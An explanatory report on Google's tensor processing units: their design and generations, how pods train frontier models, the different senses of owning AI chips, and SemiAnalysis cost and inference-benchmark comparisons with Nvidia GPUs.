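# Google's tensor processing units and the strategic value of owning AI chips

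## What is a TPU, and what does it mean to own AI chips?

A tensor processing unit (TPU) is a computer chip that Google designs for the arithmetic of neural networks, the type of program behind modern AI. Google began using TPUs in 2015 and announced the eighth generation in 2026. The company trains and runs its Gemini models on them, and they also power Search, Photos and Maps, according to its product page, *Tensor Processing Units*. For years Google kept most of its TPUs for itself, but by November 2026 it had nearly 100 customers for them, according to *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* by Amin Vahdat (2026), Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure. Some of these customers, including Anthropic, sell models that compete with Gemini.

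People use the phrase "owning a chip" to mean several quite different things. How much a company gains from designing its own AI chips, and whether it gives that gain away by supplying rivals, depends partly on which meaning is intended.

### What the chip does

Running a neural network mostly consists of multiplying and adding numbers. *An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)* (Sato and Young, 2017) gives an example with three inputs and two artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies each input by its own number, called a weight, and adds up the results. This takes six multiplications and two sums, which can be written as a single matrix multiplication. Google's production networks in 2016 had between 5 million and 100 million weights each, and the largest models now have trillions.

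An accelerator is a chip that does this matrix arithmetic much faster than a general-purpose processor (CPU). The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia and AMD sell. Sato and Young compare the chips by how many operations each completes in one tick of its clock. A basic CPU completes a few, a GPU of the time tens of thousands, and the first TPU up to 128,000. They liken this to printing a document one character, one line or one page at a time. The first TPU reached that number with a grid of 65,536 simple multipliers and very little else, so it was unsuitable for ordinary computing.

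Accelerators train neural networks and run them. During training, the computer feeds examples through the network and adjusts its weights a little at a time until the output is good enough. Inference is the use of the finished network, for instance to answer a typed question. A big training run keeps thousands of chips busy on one problem for weeks or months, so the links between chips matter a great deal. In inference, a person or another program is usually waiting, so response time is a priority. Google set a limit of about 7 milliseconds for one of its early applications.

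The two jobs also needed different kinds of numbers. The first TPU multiplied eight-bit whole numbers, which are precise enough to run many trained networks. Training at the time nearly always required floating-point numbers, which can express very small and very large values, so the chip could run a network but not train one.

### From one inference chip to eight generations

Google's engineers discussed special chips as early as 2006 but decided against them, because the few programs that would have benefited could run almost for free on spare capacity. According to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), that changed in 2013, when a projection showed that Google would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. The company bought GPUs for training and started a rush project to build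 its own inference chip, aiming for ten times the performance per dollar of a GPU. The chip was in service fifteen months later.

Google revealed the TPU to the public in May 2016. By then, Google said, TPUs were helping to rank search results and had powered AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Jouppi and colleagues at Google measured the chip at roughly 15 to 30 times the speed of an Nvidia K80 GPU and an Intel CPU on the company's own inference work. That result depends on which chips they chose for the comparison. They left out Nvidia's Maxwell GPU because it lacked the protection against memory errors that Google required in its servers.

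The second generation, in 2017, could train models as well as run them. It also introduced the pod, the largest group of TPUs that Google joins with its own high-speed links, which then had 256 chips. Google reported that a translation model that had taken a full day to train on 32 of the best GPUs took an afternoon on an eighth of a pod. Outsiders could begin renting TPUs through Google Cloud in February 2018, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's TPU chips for AI are now available on its public cloud* (2018). A board of four chips rented for $6.50 an hour, according to TOP500, and supplies were limited.

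*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the peak speed of one chip rose from 46 trillion operations a second in 2017 to 2,307 trillion in 2025, in the same number format. The 2025 chip, Ironwood, is the seventh generation, and its pods hold 9,216 chips. In April 2026 Google announced an eighth generation in two versions, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference, and in November it added two more. Google's product page still listed all four as "coming soon" in mid-November, so Ironwood was the newest TPU generally available.

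### Merchant chips and custom chips

Nvidia's GPUs are merchant chips, meaning Nvidia designs them to sell to anyone. The TPU and Amazon's Trainium are custom chips, which a company designs, or pays someone to design, for its own use. A merchant chip has to suit many buyers. In *Google TPUs are becoming a market product*, the analyst Peddie describes Nvidia's GPUs as flexible processors with a large body of software, called CUDA, that supports a broad range of models. He says TPUs are built for a narrower set of tasks and do better than GPUs in some situations and worse in others.

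A chip built for a narrow purpose can go out of date quickly, because a new accelerator takes two to three years to design, make and install, and AI methods can change a lot in that time. The TPU has so far avoided this, despite early warnings from sceptics. Google's researchers published the Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, in 2017, after the second TPU was in service. By 2026 Transformers made up 74% of the work on Google's training TPUs, and Jouppi and colleagues say the chip's basic design had hardly changed.

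The line between custom chips and chips made for other companies has blurred now that Google rents out TPUs and even places them in customers' own buildings. It still makes sense to call the TPU a custom chip, because Google designs it with its own models in mind. Vahdat says in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google designed the latest chips together with Google DeepMind, the lab that makes Gemini, and sized the memory on TPU 8i to suit models that reason at length.

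### How a TPU gets made

Google decides what a TPU such as the 8t should be able to do, how much memory it should have and how many to order. A design partner then helps turn that plan into a detailed circuit layout that a factory can make. Broadcom, an American chip company, is the partner for the 8t. It was Google's only design partner from 2015 until MediaTek of Taiwan joined for the eighth generation. *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy* (Tom's Hardware) reports that MediaTek handles the 8i. Broadcom's place is secure until at least 2031, though *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role* (Liu, 2026) reports that Google is adding more partners.

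TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the chip because neither Google nor Broadcom has a factory that can. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the processor. Only three large suppliers make this fast type of memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The 8t has 216 gigabytes of it. TSMC also joins the processor and memory in one package, a delicate step for which customers book capacity in advance. MediaTek's first booking for the TPU programme was 20,000 wafers, with talk of 150,000 by 2027. Nvidia depends on TSMC and the same memory makers, so it competes with Google for their capacity.

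Finished chips are mounted on boards, four to a board in every training generation up to Ironwood, and the boards go into racks in a data centre, where they need cooling and a great deal of electricity. Vahdat calls power a binding constraint alongside the supply of chips. A company can't use its chips without a grid connection. Google takes part in the first and last steps of this chain and relies on other firms for most of the steps in between.

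### Counting compute and its cost

Compute means the accelerator capacity that someone has available. Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). One H100e is the peak arithmetic speed of an Nvidia H100, a GPU from 2022. In the same number format, an H100 peaks at about 990 trillion operations a second and an Ironwood chip at 2,307 trillion, so one Ironwood chip counts as about 2.3 H100e and a full pod as about 21,500.

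A chip's peak arithmetic speed is a theoretical maximum, and real programs fall short of it. Utilisation, often abbreviated MFU for "model FLOP utilisation", is the share of that peak that a training run uses. Goodput is the share of a run's time spent making useful progress. For example, a run that spends a tenth of its time recovering from failures has a goodput of 90%.

Total cost of ownership (TCO) is the full cost of a chip over its life, including its server, network, building and power, and analysts usually quote it per hour. Comparing chips requires TCO, peak speed and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that programs actually reach. A chip that costs a third less per hour than another with the same peak speed saves nothing if its utilisation is only two thirds as high. Jouppi and colleagues add that electricity for new data centres is so scarce that designers now focus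 more on performance per watt than on performance per dollar of TCO.

### Four things that "owning chips" can mean

Design control is the power to decide a chip's design and how many to order. Owning the hardware means having the chips on one's own books, whoever designed them. Operating it means running the data centre, which involves installing and powering the chips and replacing those that fail. Having the use of chips means being able to run one's own programs on them, which a company can do by renting them.

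Most statistics count only the second of these. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own over 70% of the world's AI compute, with Google owning the most. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable models of their time, but they have very small shares in such a count because they get almost all their compute from cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet. The table shows where five companies stand on all four measures as of late 2026.

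| Company | Design control | Owns the hardware | Operates it | Has the use of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes: the TPU | Yes, more than any other company | Yes | Yes; also rents and sells capacity to others |
| Amazon | Yes: Trainium | Yes, though mostly Nvidia GPUs so far | Yes | Yes; also rents capacity to others |
| Meta | Partly: its own accelerators, beside many merchant GPUs | Yes, mostly Nvidia GPUs so far | Yes | Yes; does not run a large cloud business, and rents some TPUs from Google |
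| OpenAI | Just beginning: Jalapeño, for inference only | Little | Little; cloud companies do it | Yes |
| Anthropic | No; uses other companies' designs | Little; mostly rents and leases | Little; cloud companies and contractors do it | Yes: TPUs, Trainium, Nvidia and AMD GPUs |

Some of these entries are matters of degree. Meta has its own chip programme and several design partners, including Broadcom and Qualcomm. Industry sources cited in *Meta, MediaTek, TSMC push AI chips to challenge Google* (Liu, 2026) said Meta's purchases of AI chips could soon catch up with Google's or Amazon's. Meta also owns and runs a great deal of hardware, but most of it is Nvidia's.

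In June 2026, OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, the first chip built to OpenAI's own design. The news agency ANI (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Broadcom Launch Jalapeno AI Chip for LLM Inference* that the chips would go into data centres with partners such as Microsoft, starting by the end of the year. OpenAI may therefore control the design of chips housed in other companies' data centres.

Anthropic's position is clearest in the prospectus it published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. The company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, while the leases it had signed but not yet begun came to about $321.4 billion by the end of June (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Under a newer arrangement, Anthropic Direct, the company leases chips itself and puts them in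 dedicated buildings run by partners. If those chips are TPUs, Google controls the design, a leasing company owns the chips, a contractor operates them and Anthropic uses them.

Leasing chips directly gives Anthropic more control over what it runs and where than renting from a cloud company does. Anthropic wants that control because its main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are also its competitors. It has warned investors that they could put their own computing needs first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A supplier might do that simply because it is short of chips, but if it withheld them to weaken a rival that needed them, economists would call it foreclosure. Of the five companies in the table, only Google and Amazon run large businesses renting out chips they designed, so only they could foreclose rivals with their own chips.

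## How does a TPU system train a frontier model?

Training repeatedly adjusts every weight in the network, using corrections called gradients. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, so the weights alone would need the memory of 11 Ironwood chips. Developers therefore spread the work over thousands of chips, and all of them normally have to finish one round of corrections before any can start the next.

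### Inside one chip

Most of the arithmetic happens in the matrix multiply unit, a grid of simple cells that measured 128 by 128 in TPU v2. Each cell holds one weight. On every clock cycle, a cell multiplies an incoming number by its weight, adds the result to a running total, and passes the incoming number and the total to its neighbours. Engineers call this a systolic array because data moves through it in pulses, like blood pumped by the heart.

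The chip saves a lot of energy by reading each number from memory once and using it many times as it crosses the grid. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026), a survey by two engineers at an Indian university, estimates that one access to off-chip memory uses 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for a calculation on the chip.

A chip's peak speed depends on the size of its grids. The v4 chip has eight grids of 16,384 cells and a clock that ticks 1.05 billion times a second (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023, *TPU v4*). Each cell does a multiplication and an addition per tick, so the chip peaks at 275 trillion operations a second. The grids are split between two large processors, or cores. Nvidia's A100 GPU, which went into service in the same year as the v4, has 108 smaller cores. Google's engineers prefer two because software then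 has fewer pieces to coordinate.

The grids need a steady supply of numbers. An Ironwood chip has 128 megabytes of fast memory on the processor and 192 gigabytes of slower HBM beside it. Many processors have a cache, circuitry that automatically keeps copies of recently used data close by. A TPU instead relies on its compiler, the program that translates a developer's code into instructions for the chip, to plan the copying between the two memories in advance. This makes the timing predictable and reduces the control circuitry the chip needs.

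TPUs work less well when a program can't tell in advance which data it will need. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), an analysis from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells to investors, reports that TPUs are slow at sorting. That is a problem for mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network, because the usual software first sorts the text by destination. Google's engineers wrote a version without the sorting and reported that it ran three to four times as fast.

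Google also changed how the chip stores numbers. A floating-point number has an exponent, which sets how large or small it can be, and a fraction, which sets how precise it is. The standard 16-bit format, FP16, has 5 bits of exponent and 10 of fraction and can't represent numbers above about 65,000. Google found that neural networks need range more than precision, so its own format, BF16, has 8 bits of exponent and 7 of fraction and reaches about 3 × 10³⁸. The chip multiplies in BF16 but adds the results in 32 bits to keep rounding errors from building up. Ironwood can also multiply eight-bit floating-point numbers (FP8), which doubles its peak speed to 4,614 trillion operations a second.

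### From one chip to a pod

Every training TPU has its own high-speed links to other TPUs. In v2 and v3, each chip had four links, and the pod formed a two-dimensional torus, a grid that wraps around at the edges so that the last chip in a row connects to the first. Since v4, each chip has had six links and the torus has had three dimensions, which shortens the paths between chips. Data needs up to 32 hops to travel between two chips in a 32 × 32 torus, but at most 16 in an 8 × 8 × 16 torus, which has the same number of chips.

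The shape of the torus affects how developers can divide up the work of training a model. They can give each group of chips different examples and combine the gradients afterwards (data parallelism), split a single large multiplication across several chips (model parallelism), or put different layers of the network on different chips (pipeline parallelism). Most big runs combine these methods, and each can use its own dimension of the torus. Jouppi and colleagues searched for better arrangements on 512 TPU v4 chips and found one that trained a language model 2.3 times as fast as a novice's plan, and another that trained GPT-3 1.2 times as fast as an expert's.

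Google builds its pods from cubes of 4 × 4 × 4 chips. Each cube's 64 chips share a rack with 16 host computers, which are ordinary servers that feed them data. Copper cables connect the chips within the rack. Each of the cube's six faces has 16 links to the outside, and these 96 links run over optical fibre to 48 optical circuit switches.

An optical circuit switch uses tiny tilting mirrors to redirect light from one fibre to another in milliseconds. With these switches Google can make any two cubes neighbours, wherever they are in the data centre. The switches and other optical parts made up less than 5% of the v4 system's cost and less than 3% of its power. They also shortened installation, because Google can use each rack of a newer pod as soon as that rack is ready, whereas it couldn't use a v3 pod until all 1,024 chips and their cables were in place.

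The table shows how the training chips and pods grew, using figures from Jouppi and colleagues' 2026 paper. Speeds are for BF16 numbers. The table omits the sixth generation, Trillium, because Google aimed it mainly at inference.

| Generation | Year | Peak speed of a chip (trillion operations a second) | HBM per chip (GB) | Chips in a pod | Peak speed of a pod (billion billion operations a second) |
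|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 46 | 16 | 256 | 0.01 |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 123 | 32 | 1,024 | 0.13 |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 275 | 32 | 4,096 | 1.1 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 459 | 96 | 8,960 | 4.1 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 2,307 | 192 | 9,216 | 21.3 |

Google's engineers say that pod speed rose 3,600-fold from TPU v2 to Ironwood, but that figure compares FP8 arithmetic on Ironwood with BF16 arithmetic on v2, which had no eight-bit mode. With BF16 on both, the increase is about 1,800-fold, because chips became 50 times faster and pods 36 times larger.

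### Keeping thousands of chips working

The chips in a training run work in step, so one failure can stop them all. The weak point is usually the host computers, and an Ironwood pod has 2,304 of them, one for every four chips. If each host is up 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the chance that all of them are up is 0.999 to the power of 2,304, or about 10%. A job that needed every chip in a pod with fixed wiring could run only a tenth of the time. For a job on 2,048 chips, all 512 hosts would be up only about 60% of the time.

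Google works around host failures by keeping spare cubes. An Ironwood pod has 144 cubes, and four jobs of 2,048 chips use 32 cubes each, leaving 16 spares. If a host fails, the optical switches disconnect its cube and connect a spare in its place. If each host is available 99.9% of the time, an average of two or three cubes will have a failed host, so 16 spares are enough. At 99%, the average would be about 21, and the pod could reliably run only three such jobs.

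Jouppi and colleagues found the same pattern for v4 pods in 2023. Without optical switches, hosts had to be up 99.9% of the time for large jobs to get reasonable goodput. With the switches, 99.0% was enough for most job sizes, though some chips had to sit idle as spares. The need for spares is also why a whole pod seldom works on a single job. In November 2025, the largest slice (part of a pod) that Google offered was 2,048 chips, according to Patel and colleagues.

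Larger training runs use many slices or pods, connected through the data centre's ordinary network. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several v5p pods of 8,960 chips each, in more than one data centre. It used data parallelism between pods, so the slower long-distance links mainly had to carry gradients.

When a part fails, a training run loses the work done since its last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes how a system of the newest chips recovers by replacing the bad chip with a spare, reloading the checkpoint and continuing from there. Repeating the lost work lowers goodput. Google reported a goodput of 97% for Gemini 1.0, which it trained on v4 chips, and 93% for the larger Gemini 2.5 run. At those rates, a hundred-day run would lose three days and seven days respectively. Google is aiming for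 more than 97% with the eighth-generation training chip, but it hasn't published a result.

High goodput doesn't mean that the chips run near their peak speed. Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, a study of the TPUs Google uses for its own work, multiply three shares together:

- how much of the time a job has all the chips it needs
- how much of that time goes into progress that the system saves
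- how close the program then comes to the chips' peak speed

The first share was above 95% for jobs of every size. For the last share, Jouppi and colleagues reported in 2023 that a large language model averaged about 60% of peak on TPU v4. As a rough illustration, multiplying these two figures by Gemini 2.5's 93% goodput gives 0.95 × 0.93 × 0.60, so about 53% of theoretical capacity would do useful arithmetic.

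Some faults don't stop the run. A slightly defective chip may return wrong answers without any error message, and these can damage the model. Ironwood has a built-in test for its multiplication grids. It also repeats a random sample of its other calculations on different circuits that would otherwise be idle, and compares the answers. Jouppi and colleagues say this has repeatedly found bad chips that every other test had missed.

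### The eighth generation

The table compares the eighth-generation training and inference chips with Ironwood. The specifications come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) and, for Ironwood, from Jouppi and colleagues.

| | Ironwood | TPU 8t (training) | TPU 8i (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (trillion operations a second) | 4,614 in FP8 | 12,600 in FP4 | 10,100 in FP4 |
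| HBM (GB) | 192 | 216 | 288 |
| HBM speed (GB a second) | 7,300 | 6,528 | 8,601 |
| On-chip memory (MB) | 128 | 128 | 384 |
| Chips in a pod | 9,216 | 9,600 | up to 1,152 |
| Layout | 3D torus | 3D torus | Boardfly |

Google says an 8t pod has nearly three times the computing performance of an Ironwood pod. Much of that gain comes from a four-bit number format, FP4, which doubles the speed of the multiplication grids, but ServeTheHome points out that not every part of training can use it. At equal precision, the 8t pod would be only about 1.4 times as fast. The 8t's HBM is also slightly slower than Ironwood's. Tom's Hardware concluded that the new TPUs still trail Nvidia's and AMD's chips on raw specifications.

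The 8i differs more from earlier TPUs. In a mixture-of-experts model, any chip may need to send data to any other, and a torus is slow for that, so the 8i uses a new layout called Boardfly, which has more direct connections between distant groups of chips. Among 1,024 chips, Boardfly cuts the longest trip from 16 hops to seven. The 8i also has three times as much on-chip memory as Ironwood, so it can hold more of the key-value cache, a record of the text so far that the model uses to generate each new word.

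The two chips that Google added in November 2026 are variations on these. The 8tx shares the 8t's design, but its host computers have AMD processors instead of Google's own, and a sealed area of the hardware protects data and model weights while the chip is using them. *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Google intends it for governments and regulated companies. The 8i Max has twice the computing power and memory of the 8i, for models that work through very long documents. *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* (Tom's Hardware) reports that it achieves this by putting two chips in one package.

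### Designing the chip, the software and the model together

Google's researchers mostly write their models in JAX, a system for numerical programming in Python that computes gradients automatically. A compiler called XLA turns the JAX program into instructions for a particular TPU. It merges operations so that data moves to and from memory less often, and it can make the chip's two cores behave like a single larger one.

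Because XLA recompiles the program for each TPU generation, Google's engineers can change the chip's instructions without breaking old code. Ironwood's instructions are more than 50% wider than v2's. Gupta and Mugazambi say that code written for Ironwood will also run on the 8i, with XLA adapting it to the new layout. Companies outside Google have a harder time, partly because the TPU version of XLA was not open source as of late 2025, so they couldn't inspect it when something went wrong.

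Google can also adjust its models to suit the chip. Its TPUs have small extra processors called SparseCores, which look up entries in the large tables that recommendation models use. In one of Google's own recommendation models, the SparseCores sat idle about a quarter of the time. Jouppi and colleagues used a search program to redesign the model and balance the work better, which made it more than 10% faster. They say a similar gain had previously taken a team of more than ten experts about half a year.

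Models also shape the hardware. Vahdat says that Google based the bandwidth of the 8t's new data centre network on the needs of training models with trillions of parameters. Google's software teams can also start work before a chip is finished. Jouppi and colleagues argue that Google therefore has tuned models ready on the day a new TPU arrives, while developers who depend on someone else's chip must wait for its release. A chipmaker could narrow that gap by giving its largest customers early access.

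### Is the stable design evidence for design control?

Jouppi and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper that the TPU's basic design held steady while the models changed almost completely. Recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, made up 29% of Google's TPU work in 2016 and under 0.5% in 2026. The stable design let Google reuse its software and tuning from one generation to the next.

That is good evidence that Google chose a sensible design, but weaker evidence that it needed its own chip to benefit from such a design. Old and new networks both rely largely on matrix multiplication, so any good matrix machine might have lasted. The paper lists six early design choices that have held up, including systolic arrays, short number formats with a wide range, HBM and custom links between chips. According to the paper, other companies' accelerators have since adopted them. Recent GPU systems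 offer much of the same. FP8 is now standard on recent hardware, according to Patel and Singh, and Nvidia now sells whole racks of 72 linked GPUs. Google had been linking TPUs within and across racks since 2017, so its lead came partly from starting earlier.

Researchers may also have adapted their models to the chips. Wongpanich and colleagues, who mostly work at Google, say that the hardware affects which models run well, and that those models then influence the next chip. Patel and Singh see something similar across the industry, and interpret a series of changes to attention, the part of a Transformer that relates each word to the others, as attempts to save memory bandwidth. If researchers prefer models that run well on the chips they have, a chip design that changes little will look farsighted partly because they chose models that suit it.

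The TPU did not suit every new kind of model equally well. The flat torus of v3 made it hard to split up large language models efficiently, and Google's engineers left those models out when they compared v3 with v4. Patel and colleagues say that until 2023 Google designed TPUs mainly for recommendation models, which need less arithmetic, and that this partly explains why the chips had lower peak speeds than Nvidia's. In the eighth generation, ServeTheHome found the 8t very similar to earlier designs, while the 8i dropped both the torus and the SparseCores.

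The 2026 paper, written entirely by Google employees, doesn't test Ironwood against GPUs of the same age. Google's 2023 paper on TPU v4 did make such a comparison, using published results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark. With about 4,100 to 4,200 chips on each side, TPU v4 was 1.15 times as fast as Nvidia's A100 at training one language model and 1.67 times as fast at training an image model, even though the A100's peak speed was 13% higher. That supports the idea that good links between chips and good software can make up for a slower chip. But Nvidia had already announced the A100's successor, the H100, by the time the paper came out.

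The optical switches are better evidence for the value of controlling the design. As far as Google's engineers know, no other company's AI accelerators use them this way. They work so well because Google designs the chip's links, the racks and the scheduling software to fit together, which is difficult for a company that buys these parts separately. The benefit still depends on having enough suitable work. Patel and Singh conclude that GPUs remain the flexible default for training and that custom chips do best on large, stable workloads. Google has many of these in Gemini, Search and advertising. A smaller developer, or one whose models changed more quickly, would probably gain less from designing its own chip.

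## Does designing its own chips make computing cheaper for Google?

Designing its own chips probably makes computing much cheaper for Google. SemiAnalysis estimates that an hour on an Ironwood chip costs Google a little over half as much as an hour on the comparable Nvidia GPU. Most of that saving comes from avoiding Nvidia's profit margin. How much Google saves on training runs and chatbot answers also depends on how well its software uses the chips, which public tests only partly measure.

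### What Nvidia earns and what Broadcom earns

Gross margin is the share of a product's price left after paying to make it. Nvidia's is about 75%, so a system that costs $100 to make sells for $400. Patel and colleagues point out that Nvidia earns its margin on the whole system, including the processors, switches, network cards, memory and cables around the GPUs.

Google also pays a supplier, Broadcom, a margin on the TPU. Patel and colleagues call that margin high, though they give no figure. But Broadcom earns it on the chip, which is only the largest of many items in the system.

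Suppose a system costs $100 to make, and the accelerators account for half of that. At Nvidia's fourfold markup, the whole system would sell for $400. Even if Broadcom charged the same markup on the accelerators, Google would pay $200 for them and $50 for everything else, or $250 in total.

Total cost of ownership includes electricity as well as hardware. Google's Ironwood chip needs about as much power as Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, according to the chip-analysis site xpu.pub, so electricity costs about the same for either chip. The percentage gap in total cost is therefore smaller than the gap in hardware prices.

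In November 2025 Patel and colleagues compared Ironwood with two Nvidia systems. The GB200 combines Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia CPUs in racks of 72 GPUs, and the GB300 is an upgraded version with more memory. They estimated that Ironwood's total cost of ownership was about 44% below the GB200's for Google. For outside customers, who also pay Google's margin, it was up to 30% below the GB200's and 41% below the GB300's.

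Patel and colleagues put the price Anthropic pays to rent an Ironwood chip at $1.60 an hour. Together with the percentages, that implies about $2.29 an hour for each GPU in a GB200, $2.71 for a GB300 and $1.28 for Google's own cost of running Ironwood. Compared with the GB200, the TPU saves about $1.01 an hour, of which Anthropic keeps $0.69 and Google earns $0.32. Anthropic probably gets a better deal than most. Patel and colleagues say its price is at the low end of what they have heard, and they expect Google to favour a customer that buys so much and helps improve the software.

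By the same estimates, Google still earns a higher operating margin on these rentals than other cloud companies earn on nearly all the large GPU deals that SemiAnalysis has studied. The prices those companies pay for their GPUs include Nvidia's margin.

Some of the saving comes from the design. The torus network that connects the chips needs fewer switches than the networks in most GPU systems. Google has also tended to run its chips below their limits, giving up some speed so that fewer of them fail.

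All of these figures are estimates from SemiAnalysis's model, and Google doesn't publish its own costs. By September 2026, SemiAnalysis estimated Google's cost at $1.03 an hour, about a fifth less than its 2025 figures imply.

### From cost per hour to cost per useful calculation

The cost of useful work combines TCO with peak speed and utilisation:

cost of useful work = hourly cost ÷ (peak speed × utilisation)

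A GB300 GPU peaks at about 5,000 trillion operations a second in FP8. Patel and colleagues use 30% as a rule of thumb for utilisation in training on Nvidia GPUs, which gives 1,500 trillion useful operations a second, or 5.4 billion billion an hour. At $2.71 an hour, a billion billion useful operations cost about 50 cents.

Ironwood can perform up to 4,614 trillion operations a second. Patel and colleagues believe that Anthropic can reach 40% utilisation on it, which gives about 6.6 billion billion useful operations an hour. At $1.60 an hour per chip, a billion billion useful operations cost about 24 cents, 52% less than on Nvidia's GB300. The same work would cost Google about 19 cents, or 62% less than on the GB300.

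The same formula gives the break-even point, the utilisation at which a TPU and a GPU do useful work at the same cost:

break-even utilisation = GPU utilisation × (TPU hourly cost ÷ GPU hourly cost) × (GPU peak speed ÷ TPU peak speed)

For Anthropic, Ironwood matches a GB300 running at 30% utilisation on the cost of useful work when its own utilisation is 0.30 × (1.60 ÷ 2.71) × (5,000 ÷ 4,614), or about 19%. For Google, which has a lower hourly cost, the figure is about 15%. The table compares the cost of useful work on Ironwood with that on a GB300 at 30% utilisation.

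| Utilisation on Ironwood | Cost to Google | Cost to Anthropic as a renter |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | the same | 27% more |
| 19% | 21% less | the same |
| 30% | 50% less | 37% less |
| 40% | 62% less | 52% less |

The 30% row assumes equal utilisation on both chips, and it already shows most of the saving. The extra saving at 40% is less certain, because 40% is what Patel and colleagues think a skilled team could reach. Their main argument is that chipmakers who sell to the public have a reason to exaggerate peak speed. Nvidia and AMD calculate it from the highest clock speed a chip can manage, even if the chip can't draw enough power to hold that speed. In tests built to push the chips as hard as possible, Nvidia's Hopper generation (which includes the H100) reached about 80% of its advertised peak, Blackwell reached a figure in the 70s, and AMD's MI300 chips were in the 50s or 60s. Google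 used its TPUs mostly in-house for years, so it had less reason to advertise a speed the chips couldn't sustain.

Utilisation also depends on who writes the software. Anthropic employs former Google compiler experts who can write low-level code for its own models. A small company that rents a few chips and runs standard software, without Google's internal tools, may do much worse. At 15% utilisation, a renter paying Anthropic's price would have been better off with the GB300, and most small renters pay more than Anthropic does.

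### InferenceX: the cost of answering questions

SemiAnalysis also runs InferenceX, a benchmark that measures how fast different chips generate text and applies estimated hourly costs. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) published the benchmark's first results for Ironwood in September 2026. The tests ran Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion weights, in FP8 on Ironwood and on the B200 and B300, which are Blackwell GPUs in ordinary servers. The software split the model across eight devices, which is four chips on Ironwood.

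The results depend on how quickly each user receives text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. A server that handles many requests at once produces more tokens in total, but each user waits longer. The table gives the figures for a customer who buys the chips. The hourly costs and the costs per token in the third row are calculated from the published ratios.

| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
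|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost per chip-hour | $1.21 | $1.73 | $2.26 |
| Tokens per second per chip, at 20 tokens a second for each user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Cost per million tokens at that setting | $0.036 | $0.054 | $0.070 |
| Average wait for the first token at that setting | 5.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Cost per million tokens at 100 tokens a second for each user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
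| Cost per million tokens when the median answer takes 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |

At the slow setting, Ironwood produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300. About 5% of that came from speed and the rest from the lower hourly cost. At 100 tokens a second, the saving against the B200 shrank to 19%, and when the median answer took about 30 seconds, the B200 was slightly cheaper. This fits the margin explanation, since Ironwood is rarely the faster chip but costs less to own.

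The figures above include the margin that an outside buyer pays. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* separates Google's cost from an outside buyer's and uses $1.03 an hour for Google. At that cost, the TPU's advantage at the slow setting rises to 77% over the B200 and 130% over the B300.

These results may not apply to other models, because Google picked the model and some models suit TPUs much better than others. Ironwood's multiplication grids are 256 cells wide, and when a matrix is narrower than that, the compiler fills the rest with zeros. The attention calculations in Meta's Llama 3 8B multiply matrices 128 wide, so they can use at most half of the grid, while those in OpenAI's gpt-oss are limited to a quarter because their matrices are 64 wide.

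Google's engineers also spent hundreds of hours tuning the software for this one model. One change to how the chip stored the model's running state raised output by 18% in one test. A customer with a different model might have to do similar work or wait for Google to do it.

Finally, the test left out some of the best ways to use Nvidia's chips. Blackwell can run models in FP4, which Nvidia recommends for inference and Ironwood doesn't support. Ibarra and colleagues excluded FP4 from the main comparison because it makes answers slightly worse, but they acknowledge that Nvidia leads when customers accept the lower quality. Nvidia's large racks can also use separate groups of GPUs to process the prompt and generate the answer. With that method, the GB300 gave about 30% more performance per dollar than Ironwood at medium response times.

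Two months later SemiAnalysis tested longer tasks in which an AI agent makes many requests in a row. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that Ironwood, running the open model GLM-5.2 in FP8, gave 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the B200, B300 and AMD's MI355X. Nvidia's chips still did better on that model in FP4. On Qwen3.5, Google's software could now use separate chips for reading prompts and writing answers, and Ironwood beat the GB300 in FP8 at every speed and roughly matched it in FP4. Ironwood was also competitive on Muse Spark Open, a Meta model designed with GPUs in mind, which partly addresses the worry about hand-picked models.

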